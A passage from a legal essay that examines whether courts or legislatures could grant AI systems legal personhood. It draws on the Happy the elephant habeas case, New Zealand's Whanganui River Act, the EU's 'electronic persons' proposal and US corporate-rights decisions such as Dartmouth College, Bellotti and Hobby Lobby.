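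The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has repeatedly sought habeas corpus for animals. It lost two chimpanzee cases in New York, both called *Lavery*, in 2014 and 2017, and the state's highest court declined to hear either appeal. Both lower courts held that chimpanzees could not have the right to habeas corpus because they could not bear legal duties. The courts disagreed about the state's habeas statute, which uses the word "person". The 2014 court thought the statute dealt only with procedure, so it looked at earlier judicial decisions instead, while the 2017 court thought the word limited the remedy to human beings.

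The group then sued on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. In June 2022 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled against her by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*. Nobody disputed the experts' evidence that elephants are self-aware, solve problems and feel empathy. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022), writing for the majority, thought this evidence made no difference, because habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans".

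DiFiore also objected to the remedy. Habeas corpus in New York normally leads to immediate release, but Happy's lawyers accepted that an elephant could not safely be set free in the Bronx and asked for a transfer to a sanctuary instead. She feared that a ruling for Happy would cast doubt on farming, medical research and pet ownership, and that judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualified or who could sue for them.

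These objections apply to an AI system at least as well. A language model has to run on somebody's computers, so its lawyers would be asking the court to move it from one owner to another. They would also have to say which of its thousands of copies was in custody. A ruling in its favour would affect every company that runs or retires software. DiFiore also left New York judges no room to grant habeas corpus to an AI system, since she wrote that extending legal personhood through habeas corpus "beyond living humans is not a matter for the courts".

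### Must a holder of rights bear duties?

DiFiore repeated the *Lavery* courts' argument that legal personhood is often connected to the capacity to bear duties. The argument seems to come from social contract theory, in which people accept obligations to one another in return for protection. On this view, chimpanzees and elephants are not parties to the contract because they cannot accept obligations.

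Infants are an obvious difficulty, since they have rights but no duties. DiFiore replied that nonhuman animals cannot meet legal obligations either individually or collectively, whereas the human species can. Judge Rowan Wilson answered in dissent that social contract theory does not let some members of a species bind the others without their consent. It also cannot explain the rights of profoundly disabled adults who may never be able to bear duties. Wilson's argument is more convincing. If a newborn has rights because other human beings can bear duties, then her rights depend on being human rather than on the capacity for duties.

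Companies can bear duties, but as DiFiore herself noted, courts do not let them use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a company in custody. Infants have this right even though they cannot bear duties. The capacity to bear duties is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the right.

An AI system might still fare better under the test than the chimpanzees did. Software can process a court order and act on it, which no chimpanzee can do. But breaching a legal duty usually carries a sanction, and an AI system owns nothing that a court could take. A legislature could change this by allowing AI systems to own property and making them liable for harm. Until then, a court that applied *Lavery* would probably refuse to recognize AI rights, but its reason for refusing would no longer apply once the legislature had acted.

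DiFiore's other objection to the comparison with companies would be harder for a statute to remove. She described companies as legal constructs through which human beings act. An AI system that claimed rights against its owner would not be acting for any human being.

### What the dissents would mean for AI

Wilson thought the majority was asking the wrong question. Happy was plainly an elephant, not a person, he wrote, but judges had used habeas corpus before for people whom the law treated as property. In 1772 an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight enslaved people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought through the state on the way from Virginia to Texas. DiFiore called the comparison between enslaved people and an elephant "odious", but Wilson's point was that judges had extended the remedy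 before legislatures were ready to act. He would have weighed what liberty was worth to Happy against what her confinement was worth to the zoo and to society.

Under Wilson's approach, an AI system's lawyers would not lose merely because it was property, was not human and could not bear duties. They would still need evidence of an interest to weigh against the owner's. Happy's lawyers had affidavits from specialists in elephant behaviour, and Wilson began from the claim that elephants suffer. He also wrote about rights for "living beings". No comparable evidence shows that a language model suffers from its situation, or even what confinement would mean for it, while its owner could easily show what the system was worth.

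Judge Jenny Rivera's dissent might extend further. By DiFiore's account, Rivera based the right to liberty on autonomy but did not define the term. The elephant experts defined an autonomous being as one that directs its behaviour through an internal cognitive process that nobody can observe, rather than simply responding by reflex. A software agent that plans and carries out a long task arguably meets that definition, whether or not it feels anything. A judge who accepted the definition would have to explain why autonomy supports a right to liberty for an elephant but not for a program. Requiring the capacity to suffer would distinguish the two, but autonomy alone would then no longer be enough to establish the right.

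### How American courts have decided who is a person

Animal cases are only part of the relevant law, since a court could instead compare an AI system with a company. Law professor Nadia Banteka, who criticizes courts for circular reasoning about personhood, studied how courts have treated companies and other artificial entities. She searched American decisions from 1809 onwards for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", and excluded cases about fetuses. This left 53 decisions: 10 from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. She then labelled the judges' reasons for treating an entity as a legal person and merged similar labels, leaving 32.

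| Reason | Share of the 53 decisions |
|---|---|
| A statute makes the entity a legal person | 47% |
| The entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
| A statute implies that the entity is a legal person | 15% |
| The entity resembles a natural person | 6% |
| Autonomy | 2% |

The figure for autonomy represents one case. Neither intelligence nor awareness has its own label, although writers on AI personhood discuss both at length. Some courts, particularly lower state courts, relied on an entity being made up of individuals, which is true of most companies but not of an AI system.

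Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI systems and prevents courts from granting it. Her figures support the first conclusion better than the second. They show how often judges mentioned a reason, not whether it decided the case, and a search for set phrases misses decisions that treated an entity as a person without using those words. The choice of cases also explains part of the result. A judge deciding whether a partnership can be sued has no reason to ask whether it is conscious, and Banteka excluded biological cases because courts used different criteria in them. If an AI system claimed rights because it could suffer, the excluded cases might be more relevant.

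Even so, the study suggests that courts are unlikely to create AI rights on their own. Judges in the study most often began with a statute, and no American statute makes an AI system a legal person.

### Whether judges can avoid the question

Forrest expects awkward cases in which an AI system might act outside the purpose it was deployed for, or run across many computers with nobody clearly in control. As Novelli and colleagues describe her view, the first rulings will probably come from local and district courts, where judges can establish the facts and may be willing to grant some protection. She expects appeal courts to be more conservative. The Australian DABUS case roughly followed this pattern, although the trial judge only accepted that the system could be named as an inventor and did not grant it any protection.

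Forrest is surely right that such disputes will reach judges, but judges can resolve most of them without deciding whether an AI system is a person. When an AI agent orders the wrong goods or a self-driving car injures someone, the court need only decide which human or company must pay. The question of personhood becomes hard to avoid only when someone claims a right for the system itself, and even then a judge can dismiss the claim for lack of capacity or standing, as the Ninth Circuit did when it held that the monkey could not sue under the Copyright Act.

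Novelli and colleagues conclude that courts are unlikely to grant AI systems legal personhood without legislation. They expect judges to proceed case by case, beginning with liability, intellectual property and consumer protection. They rely mainly on Banteka's study, although they give its figure for the ability to sue as 15 percent instead of 40. They also assume that AI will not reach human-level intelligence for some time, which many AI developers would now dispute. Their legal argument does not depend on that assumption, because the courts in Banteka's sample hardly ever asked how intelligent an entity was.

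They allow for one exception, in which courts might recognise AI systems that had long exercised rights and filled social roles in practice, as companies did before the law fully accounted for them. An AI system would find it hard to build such a record alone, because modern banks and land registries require the name of a legal person at the start, whereas a medieval monastery could hold land for generations while lawyers worked out who owned it. The system would probably have to operate through a company.

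## Whether legislatures could create AI rights

DiFiore and Millett both left the creation of new rights holders to legislatures, which can declare that a new kind of legal person exists, while courts have to work with existing laws and precedents. Chesterman expects that if one country did this for AI systems, others would probably recognise them too. He notes that temples in India and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador already have legal personality.

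A statute could also remove most of the obstacles that AI systems face in court, by giving them the capacity to sue and property whose loss would give them standing. Judges would not have to ask whether they resembled human beings.

### What a personhood statute must settle

A statute that said only "AI systems are legal persons" would achieve very little. Judges would still have to work out which system held the rights, who could speak for it, what it owned, what it owed and how its status could end. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* is the best example of a statute that deals with such questions, because a river, like an AI system, is not a group of people. Kelly (2020) describes the Act as the first in the world to grant legal personhood to a river. According to *Whanganui Personhood* (2017), a 2014 New Zealand statute had already made the forest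 of Te Urewera, 821 square miles of ancestral Tūhoe land, a legal person that owns itself and has a board as its guardian.

#### The holder

The Whanganui Act gives Te Awa Tupua "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Other sections define that person to include the main river, its tributaries, the lakes and wetlands connected to them, and their beds, all within a catchment marked on an official survey plan.

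The river remains the same legal person when it changes course, but the Act also has rules for how land ownership changes. If the river shifts onto certain kinds of public land, that land becomes the river's property. If it moves off a stretch of formerly public land, ownership generally returns to the Crown, meaning the New Zealand state.

An AI statute could borrow this approach. A public register could identify a model by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its file of weights, and the statute could list the kinds of update after which the model remains the same legal person. The statute would also need a rule about copies, for which the New Zealand Act offers no guidance because a river cannot be copied.

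#### Those who speak for it

Two people, who together hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, act in the river's name. The Māori tribes (iwi) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both for three years. Both sides must agree to remove either person. The office holders must act in the river's interests and publish an audited report each year. The first were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, and the Whanganui Chronicle reported that their role represents neither the Crown nor iwi.

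Much of this would suit an AI system, especially the rule that neither nominator can dismiss a guardian alone, but finding nominators would be difficult. The minister responsible for the settlement told the NZ Herald that Whanganui iwi had fought for recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s. Most of the obvious candidates to nominate an AI system's guardians, like those to serve as its next friend, would work for its developer, which may save money by switching the system off.

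A river's guardians also have a fair idea of what is good for it, because they can measure pollution and count fish. An AI system's guardians could ask the system what it wanted, but the way its developer trained it would have shaped the answer.

The guardians exercise all of the river's legal powers. The same rule might be enough to enforce an AI system's right against deletion, but it fits poorly with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which the system makes its own bargains. A statute could let the system make small contracts alone and require a guardian's approval for large ones.

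#### Its assets

The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river, which may not sell or mortgage them and can lease them only for terms of less than 35 years. The river also holds a fund for its health and well-being, to which the settlement contributed NZ$30 million. The river does not own the water or the fish. People who want to take water do not need the guardians' consent, and existing permits and private property rights continue. Legal personhood therefore gives the river less control over its water than one might expect.

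The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be ownership of its own weights. A ban on selling the weights would prevent a guardian from selling the system it was meant to protect. But the Crown gave away land it already owned, and private owners keep their parts of the riverbed unless they agree in writing to transfer them. A legislature could likewise give legal personality to a publicly owned model or to one that its developer donated. If an American legislature gave a company's commercial model ownership of its own weights, the company could demand compensation for the lost property.

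An AI system would also need an income, because a model stops running when nobody pays for its chips and electricity. The Whanganui River, by contrast, would keep flowing even if its fund were empty. A right to exist would be of little use to a model that could not pay those bills, unless the statute required someone else to pay them.

#### Its duties

As a landowner, the river might have had to pay to clean up old pollution. The New Zealand Parliament excluded that liability, along with liability for existing structures and for public access, and left the Crown responsible for contamination from when it owned the land. The river's two guardians are responsible for its other liabilities in their official role, but they are not personally liable if they act in good faith.

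A similar division could work for AI, with the developer remaining liable for defects that predate the system's independence. It would not cover new harm by the system, which could go beyond the flooding a river can cause to include fraud or breaking into a hospital's computers. An AI statute would have to specify who pays when the system causes harm and runs out of money, and whether a court can order changes to its weights.

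#### How its status ends

The Act appears to have no procedure for ending the river's personhood. Its drafters knew how to write one, since the same Act dissolved an older body, the Whanganui River Maori Trust Board, transferred its assets and debts to new trustees and let them take over its lawsuits. A river has little need of such a clause. Parliament could end the river's status by repealing the Act, but that would break a settlement that took well over a century to reach.

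Because developers replace their models every few months, an AI statute would have to specify whether retiring a system ends the legal person, who pays its creditors, who receives anything left over, and whether someone must keep a copy of the weights. It would also have to specify whether a court could end the status of a dangerous system, and what evidence the court would need.

Even a complete statute has to fit with the rest of the law. The New Zealand Parliament specified the river's status under six other Acts, on subjects from charities to maritime transport, and treated the river and its guardians as one person for tax. A legislature that gave AI systems broad rights would have to specify their status under many more laws.

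### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known attempt to interest a legislature in AI personhood focused on liability for damage. In May 2016, Mady Delvaux's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" with "specific rights and obligations". On 16 February 2017, the full Parliament adopted a revised text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which no longer mentioned rights for electronic persons and described them as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

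The Parliament was worried about accidents for which nobody could be held liable. For example, a delivery robot might learn from experience to take a short cut along a cycle path, and injure a cyclist. Under the European product liability rules of the time, the cyclist had to prove her injury, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them. She might fail if the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the dangerous behaviour later. If its owner had also been careful, she might have nobody to claim from. The Parliament expected this problem to grow as robots became more autonomous.

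The European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study six possible responses. The first five involved compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for people who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Electronic personhood came last, and only as an option for "the long run". The Parliament said that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. In an annex of detailed recommendations on liability, it called for insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons.

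Ehrett (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that the Parliament was concerned with assigning liability, not with conferring freestanding rights. Some rights would probably have followed anyway, because a robot can pay damages only if it has money of its own or a fund held for it. It is doubtful that today's chatbots would have qualified as smart robots, because the Parliament's proposed definition required "at least a minor physical support", which suggests a machine with some kind of body.

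#### The objection that humans would escape liability

In an open letter, 156 AI experts from 14 countries opposed electronic personhood. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main legal objection in a 2017 article. According to Novelli and colleagues, the three argued that legal personhood for AI could shield manufacturers and developers from responsibility for what their systems do. Chesterman draws on the same article in his example of the self-driving car that owns nothing.

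The objection is about prevention as well as compensation. Suppose a manufacturer expects its robots to cause ten accidents, each costing the victim €500,000, and could prevent all of them with a €2 million redesign. If the manufacturer must pay the victims in full, the redesign is worthwhile because it avoids €5 million in damages. If each robot is a separate legal person with €50,000, and the victims can claim only from the robots, the accidents cost the manufacturer at most €500,000, so it would save money by not redesigning the robots.

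Limited liability can shield a company's owners in much the same way, but Novelli and colleagues think there is less reason to accept this risk for AI. Limited liability encourages investors to pool their money in a business, whereas an AI system usually has no such group of investors behind it.

This is a strong argument against making robots liable instead of their makers, but it does not rule out making both liable and letting the victim claim from either. The Parliament did not say which arrangement it had in mind. It did say that, except in cases of property damage, victims should not receive less compensation merely because a nonhuman agent had harmed them. But if the maker remains fully liable, insurance could provide nearly everything the robot's liability would add, and more simply.

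The Parliament's proposal for limited liability deserved a larger share of the criticism than it received. It would have let manufacturers, programmers, owners and users cap what they owed by paying into a fund, without making any robot a legal person. Much of the danger Bryson and her co-authors described could therefore arise even if no legislature recognised electronic persons.

#### What happened to the proposal

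The Parliament's resolution was a request without legal force. The law firm Dentons explained that the Commission could draft a directive or refuse, but had to justify a refusal. An expert group appointed by the Commission then advised against legal personhood. According to Novelli and colleagues, the group recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for high-risk systems, and compulsory insurance. It also recommended that operators keep records of what their systems did and bear the burden of proof if the records were missing.

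Later EU legislation treats AI as a product. The AI Act imposes duties on the companies that develop and use AI systems, and the EU has revised its product liability rules. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to sue, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to industry resistance and disagreement among member states. The EU has abandoned the idea of electronic persons without adopting all the measures that were meant to make it unnecessary. Even so, Ehrett reports that the idea has not reappeared in later resolutions.

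### Congress and the states

In the United States, a state legislature could probably act first. States make most of the law on contracts, property, injuries and the formation of companies, and can change it without permission from Congress. A state could pass a statute letting a registered AI system own a bank account and sue a customer who did not pay.

Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but these include regulating commerce between the states, which would cover most commercial AI. It can also create legal persons when they help it use its powers. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's creation of a national bank, although the Constitution does not mention banks or corporations. Congress could therefore set up a federal register of AI persons, at least for systems that do business across state lines.

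When valid federal and state laws conflict, federal law prevails. If Congress gave registered AI systems the right to make contracts nationwide, a state could not refuse to enforce those contracts merely because an AI system had made them. If Congress prohibited banks from opening accounts for AI systems, a state could not authorise its own banks to open them.

Congress cannot order a state legislature to grant AI personhood or forbid it from doing so. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate betting itself but may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass. A federal ban on AI personhood would therefore have to regulate what people, companies and AI systems may do. For example, a ban on AI systems owning property used in interstate commerce would be much more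 likely to survive than an order to states not to recognise AI systems as legal persons.

A state could make an AI system a person for every purpose of state law, but the system would still not be an "individual" who can be an inventor under the federal Patent Act. Courts, rather than the state legislature, would decide whether the system had rights under the US Constitution.

Other states might not cooperate either. They usually recognise companies formed elsewhere, and the Constitution generally requires them to respect the judgments of one another's courts, but it gives much less force to one state's statutes in another. An AI system might therefore own a bank account in Nevada while a court in Ohio treated the money as its developer's. Until Congress or the Supreme Court settled the matter, a system's rights could depend on where somebody sued.

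### Whether any legislature has done it

No legislature appears to have given an AI system legal rights of its own. Novelli and colleagues count Sophia's largely symbolic Saudi citizenship as the only case in which an AI was formally granted personhood. Chesterman mentions another publicity stunt from 2017, when Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot that played a seven-year-old boy.

Ehrett, who opposes AI personhood, wrote in April 2026 that its recognition in at least some places seemed only a matter of time. His evidence includes the European resolution, chatbot companies' free speech arguments in court, and the interest of retired judges such as Forrest. None of this shows a legislature preparing to act. The European proposal failed, and the companies were defending themselves. The Ohio bill that Ehrett discusses would instead declare that no AI system can be a legal person.

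## How companies came to hold constitutional rights

State legislatures create companies by statute, but the courts have decided which of the US Constitution's protections a company can claim. An AI system could acquire rights in the same way. A legislature might make it a legal person for some modest commercial purpose, and judges might later recognise constitutional rights that the legislature could not remove.

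Ehrett notes that at the American founding, a business company had only the powers its charter gave it. Judges have since extended companies' rights by treating the charter as a contract, protecting the people behind the company, and protecting speech regardless of who the speaker is.

### The charter as a contract

In 1769 George III granted a charter to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which had grown out of a charity school for Native American children. The charter named twelve trustees and let them choose their own successors. By 1816 the trustees had allied themselves with the Federalist Party. Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that the Jeffersonians who took over the state government that year were determined to gain control of the college. The legislature raised the number of trustees to 21, let the state's executive appoint the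 new ones, and created a board of overseers with power over the college's most important decisions. The old trustees objected, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

The Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Dartmouth College's charter was a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, and that New Hampshire had taken on the Crown's obligations under it. The donors had given money and land on the understanding that trustees of their choosing would manage the college. New Hampshire broke that agreement when it put its own appointees in control.

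The case was difficult because nobody with a financial stake was complaining. The donors had given their property away, and no individual student had a claim to the college. The trustees did complain, but they had no personal interest in the college's funds. Marshall answered that the trustees represented the donors and could enforce the bargain on their behalf. He admitted that the framers had probably not been thinking of college charters when they wrote the clause, but he applied it anyway because its words covered the case and he saw no strong reason for an exception. A later court could use the same method to apply an old clause to an entity that its drafters had never imagined.

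Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* and extended the reasoning to business. In a separate opinion, he classed banks, insurers and canal companies with private shareholders as private corporations, even if the government had chartered them and the public used them. The state could not rewrite a private corporation's charter unless it had reserved the power to do so in the charter, and legislatures soon began reserving that power.

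In the Dartmouth College decision, Marshall wrote that the Court had confined itself to the trustees' rights as representatives of the donors and founders. The Heritage Foundation goes further, reading the decision as protecting the college itself, as distinct from its teachers, trustees and students. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) criticizes scholars for finding "talismanic meaning" in two of Marshall's sentences, which call a corporation an artificial being and the "mere creature of law", with only the properties its charter gives it. Read alone, those sentences limit what a company can claim. The college won because people had made a bargain with the state. The decision protected the terms of that bargain but did not give the college freedom of speech or religion.

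### Rights held for the people behind the company

A derivative right is one that a company holds to protect the people behind it. If a state seized a company's warehouse without paying, the shareholders would bear the loss. Letting the company claim compensation protects all of them without each having to sue separately.

This reasoning supports the rule that companies are "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment. But the case usually credited with the rule, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), contains almost no reasoning about it. California let individuals, but not railroads, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The railroads argued that this denied them the equal protection of the laws. According to the official report, reprinted by Reclaim Democracy, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the lawyers spoke that the Court did not wish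 to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause "applies to these corporations", because all the justices thought that it did.

In his written judgment in *Santa Clara Co. v. South. Pac. Railroad*, Justice John Marshall Harlan ruled for the railroads because state officials had wrongly included the fences along the tracks in their valuation and nobody could separate that part of the tax from the rest. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether companies were persons. Waite's remark concerned only one clause, and he gave no reason for it, but it did show what the justices believed. Later courts cited the case as if it had settled the question.

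The Court gave a reason two years later in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, where it described private corporations as merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose. In *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, an extract from his book *The Line*, the law professor James Boyle (2024) argues that courts have never had one accepted theory of corporate personhood and have often found justifications for their decisions after making them. This order of events fits his argument.

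*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) is the clearest modern example of derivative reasoning. The Green family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, and the Hahn family owned Conestoga Wood Specialties, which made cabinet parts. Federal rules required their companies' health insurance to cover contraceptives, including some that the families believed could destroy an embryo. The companies sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening a "person's" religious exercise without a strong enough justification.

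The government argued that the companies could not sue because they existed to make a profit, and that their owners could not sue because the rules applied only to the companies. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) rejected these arguments by five votes to four because they would have forced business owners to choose between defending their religious liberty and the benefits of incorporation. Justice Samuel Alito called the inclusion of companies among "persons" a familiar legal fiction and wrote that "the purpose of this fiction is to provide protection for human beings" (reprinted by Teaching American History).

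A few months before the decision, the law professor Caroline Corbin argued in *Corporate Religious Liberty* (2014) that whether a constitutional right extends to companies depends on what the clause is meant to protect, not on the word "person". Religious liberty, in her view, protects the consciences of human beings. She also warned that religious exemptions for employers would deprive employees of the protection of employment law. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, added that the rules required only the companies, not the Greens or the Hahns personally, to provide insurance.

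The objection is strong. Owners who incorporate usually want the law to treat the company as separate from them when it owes money, but Hobby Lobby's owners wanted the law to disregard that separation when their beliefs were at stake. The Court's answer is more persuasive for a family firm whose owners share a faith than for a listed company with a million shareholders, and the ruling covered only closely held companies, which have few owners.

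*Hobby Lobby* also rests on a statute. The Court did not hold that the First Amendment gives for-profit companies religious freedom, and Alito wrote that Congress had gone far beyond what the Constitution required. Congress could therefore exclude companies from the Act through ordinary legislation.

### Speech protected whoever the speaker is

In November 1976 Massachusetts voted on whether to let the state tax higher incomes at higher rates. Two banks and three other companies, including the razor maker Gillette, wanted to pay for publicity against the proposal. A state statute made it a crime for a company to spend money on a ballot question that did not materially affect its business. Under the statute, a question solely about taxing individuals never counted as materially affecting a company's business. A company that broke the law could be fined up to $50,000, and its officers could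 be imprisoned for up to a year.

The legislature had added and then revised that last provision because companies kept winning in court. In 1962 the state's highest court ruled that an earlier version of the ban did not cover a similar campaign. The legislature tightened the wording, lost again in 1972, and tightened it once more in 1975.

This time the state court upheld the ban. It held that a company's right to speak followed from its right to property, so the company could claim First Amendment protection only on issues that materially affected its business or assets. Under that theory, a brewery could have campaigned against a tax on beer but probably not against the death penalty.

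In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the statute suppressed speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, rather than whether companies have the same rights as human beings. An argument about taxes before a referendum plainly was such speech. He wrote that the capacity of speech to inform the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source", according to Princeton University's edited text of the opinion.

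This is listener-based protection, which protects speech for the sake of its audience, whoever or whatever produced it. Massachusetts voters had an interest in hearing the banks' arguments, regardless of what kind of entity a bank is. An encyclopedia entry, *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, calls this the first case to hold explicitly that freedom of speech is not a "purely personal" right.

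Massachusetts replied that company money could drown out ordinary citizens. Powell found no evidence that companies had dominated or even significantly influenced the state's referendums. Voters had rejected the 1976 proposal while the ban was in force. Massachusetts also argued that shareholders should not have to pay for political views they disagreed with. Powell answered that the statute protected them poorly, because it let companies lobby legislators against their shareholders' wishes but banned referendum campaigns even when every shareholder supported them.

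The dissenters thought a company's origins in state law should count for more. Justice Byron White argued that a state that gives companies special economic advantages may stop them from using the resulting wealth to gain an unfair advantage in politics. Justice William Rehnquist cited Marshall's description of a corporation as a creature of law, and saw no reason why a company formed to make money needed a right to campaign.

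*Bellotti* did not cover elections for public office. Powell wrote in a footnote that a company's right to speak on public issues "implies no comparable right" in candidate campaigns, where spending might make politicians feel indebted to the company. The Court extended the right to speak to those campaigns in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which a nonprofit company wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The justices held, five to four, that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a company. Companies may now spend as much as they like supporting a candidate if they act independently of the campaign, but federal law still bans them from giving money directly to candidates.

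*Citizens United* extended business companies' First Amendment rights to candidate elections. Ehrett treats it as the decision that most notably gave companies those rights, but *Bellotti* had already protected Gillette and two banks 32 years earlier. *Citizens United* relied partly on derivative reasoning, since Justice Anthony Kennedy described companies as associations of citizens. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had joined the *Bellotti* majority, dissented, writing that companies have no consciences, beliefs or feelings of their own.

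Congress could not reverse the decision by statute. In September 2014, 54 senators voted to advance a constitutional amendment that would have let legislatures limit election spending again, six short of the 60 needed even to end debate.

### Rights that courts have refused

Courts have also denied companies some of the rights they claimed. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of a tobacco company refused to hand over its papers to a grand jury investigating breaches of competition law. The Fifth Amendment says that no person can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held that this privilege belongs to individuals and that a company cannot claim it. The justices reasoned that a state that charters a company keeps the right to find out whether the company has obeyed the law. But they also held that the Fourth Amendment protects companies from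 unreasonable searches, and they found this demand for papers too broad.

In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court required a man who ran two small companies to produce their records, even though he feared the records would incriminate him. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and as the Constitutional Accountability Center notes, the Court said that people acting for a company cannot claim their "purely personal privileges". This fits awkwardly with *Hobby Lobby*, in which the owners' personal beliefs excused their companies from a legal duty. The better explanation is that prosecutors often have little evidence of fraud or price-fixing except a company's own records, so a company with this privilege could block enforcement of much of the law that applies to it.

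*FCC v. AT&T* (2011) was about a statute rather than the Constitution. A trade association that included some of AT&T's competitors asked the Federal Communications Commission for documents from an investigation into whether AT&T had overcharged a government programme for schools. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if their release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". Federal law defines "person" to include companies, so AT&T argued that "personal" must include them too.

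The Court unanimously rejected this. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that an adjective's meaning does not always match that of its related noun, since "crabbed" has little to do with crabs, and that people do not call a company's secrets personal. The statute in *Hobby Lobby* also used "person" in a sense that could include companies, but the company won that case. The word alone therefore did not decide either case.

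No American court has held that companies have a constitutional right to vote. The amendments that protect voting rights refer to citizens, and an ordinary company does not count as a citizen for that purpose. A legislature can still give companies some influence over who votes. In the City of London, the historic financial district, businesses appoint human voters for local elections, and businesses with larger workforces can appoint more of them.

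Corbin's test explains these refusals better than any general theory of personhood. The Fifth Amendment privilege stops the state from forcing people to convict themselves, and the right to vote gives citizens a share in government. Neither purpose requires protecting a company. The test still leaves judges considerable freedom, because they disagree about what a clause is for. Powell thought the First Amendment was meant to inform the public, while White put more weight on individual self-expression, which a company formed to make money does little to serve.

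### Marshall's assurance about political power

Boyle draws a warning for AI from *Dartmouth College*. He quotes the description of a corporation as an "artificial being" and says Justice Story then reassured readers that creating such a being did not give it political rights. Both passages are in Marshall's opinion, not Story's. Marshall wrote that immortality no more gives a corporation "political power, or a political character" than it would a human being.

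Boyle thinks *Citizens United* shows how wrong this turned out to be. He concludes that the law should decide separately whether a being has any legal status and what rights come with it. Protesters against the European Parliament's "electronic persons" may have sensed that a label adopted for convenience can turn into something more, and Boyle thinks the history of companies supports them. He also predicts that the dispute over corporate rights will immediately become part of any debate about rights for AI, even if lawmakers grant personhood for purely economic reasons.

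The history is slightly less dramatic than Boyle suggests. New Hampshire argued that the college was in effect a public institution, which the legislature could reorganise. Marshall replied that a charter does not make a college part of the government, any more than teaching makes a private tutor a public official. His remark about political power was part of this defence of the college against the state, not a promise that companies would stay out of politics.

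Boyle's warning does not depend on that promise. Marshall also wrote that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it, expressly or as incidental to its existence. But the *Bellotti* majority protected the companies' speech without tracing the right to their charters. A legislature that gave AI systems a short list of rights could not be sure courts would stop at that list.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

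The Supreme Court has not abandoned any of these lines of reasoning since the start of 2025. Its most relevant recent decision concerns First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an incorporated charity in New Jersey that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres. The state's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice, which argued that the subpoena would frighten away donors. A federal court dismissed the case because the subpoena alone had not yet caused a legal injury.

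On 29 April 2026 the justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the charity had shown "a present injury to its First Amendment associational rights" (Mealey's, *In Unanimous Reversal, High Court Finds Injury To Associational Rights*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that a burden on constitutional rights can be an injury even without physical harm or lost money (Reason, 2026). The ruling makes it easier for incorporated groups to bring such cases to federal court, but the Court decided only that First Choice could sue. The ruling would not give an AI system standing, because the system would first have to show that it held a constitutional right. The reasoning is also largely derivative, because the charity's complaint depended on the fears of its human donors.

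Another decision called *FCC v. AT&T* went against the company on 4 June 2026. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton, AT&T claimed a right to a jury trial when the Federal Communications Commission imposes a financial penalty. Eight justices rejected the claim because the commission's order does not force anyone to pay. To collect, the government must go to court, where the case starts afresh. That reasoning would also apply to a human being, so the decision did not narrow the rights of companies in particular.

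In 2025 the Court upheld the federal law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the companies' challenge. Later that year they ruled unanimously for an incorporated Catholic charity. Wisconsin had refused it a tax exemption because it neither preached to the people it helped nor limited its help to Catholics. Religious organisations already had First Amendment rights long before this ruling, which did not extend those rights to ordinary businesses.

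### If no human stood behind the company

All the companies in these cases had human owners, donors, trustees or managers. Which of the courts' arguments would still apply to an entity that had none?

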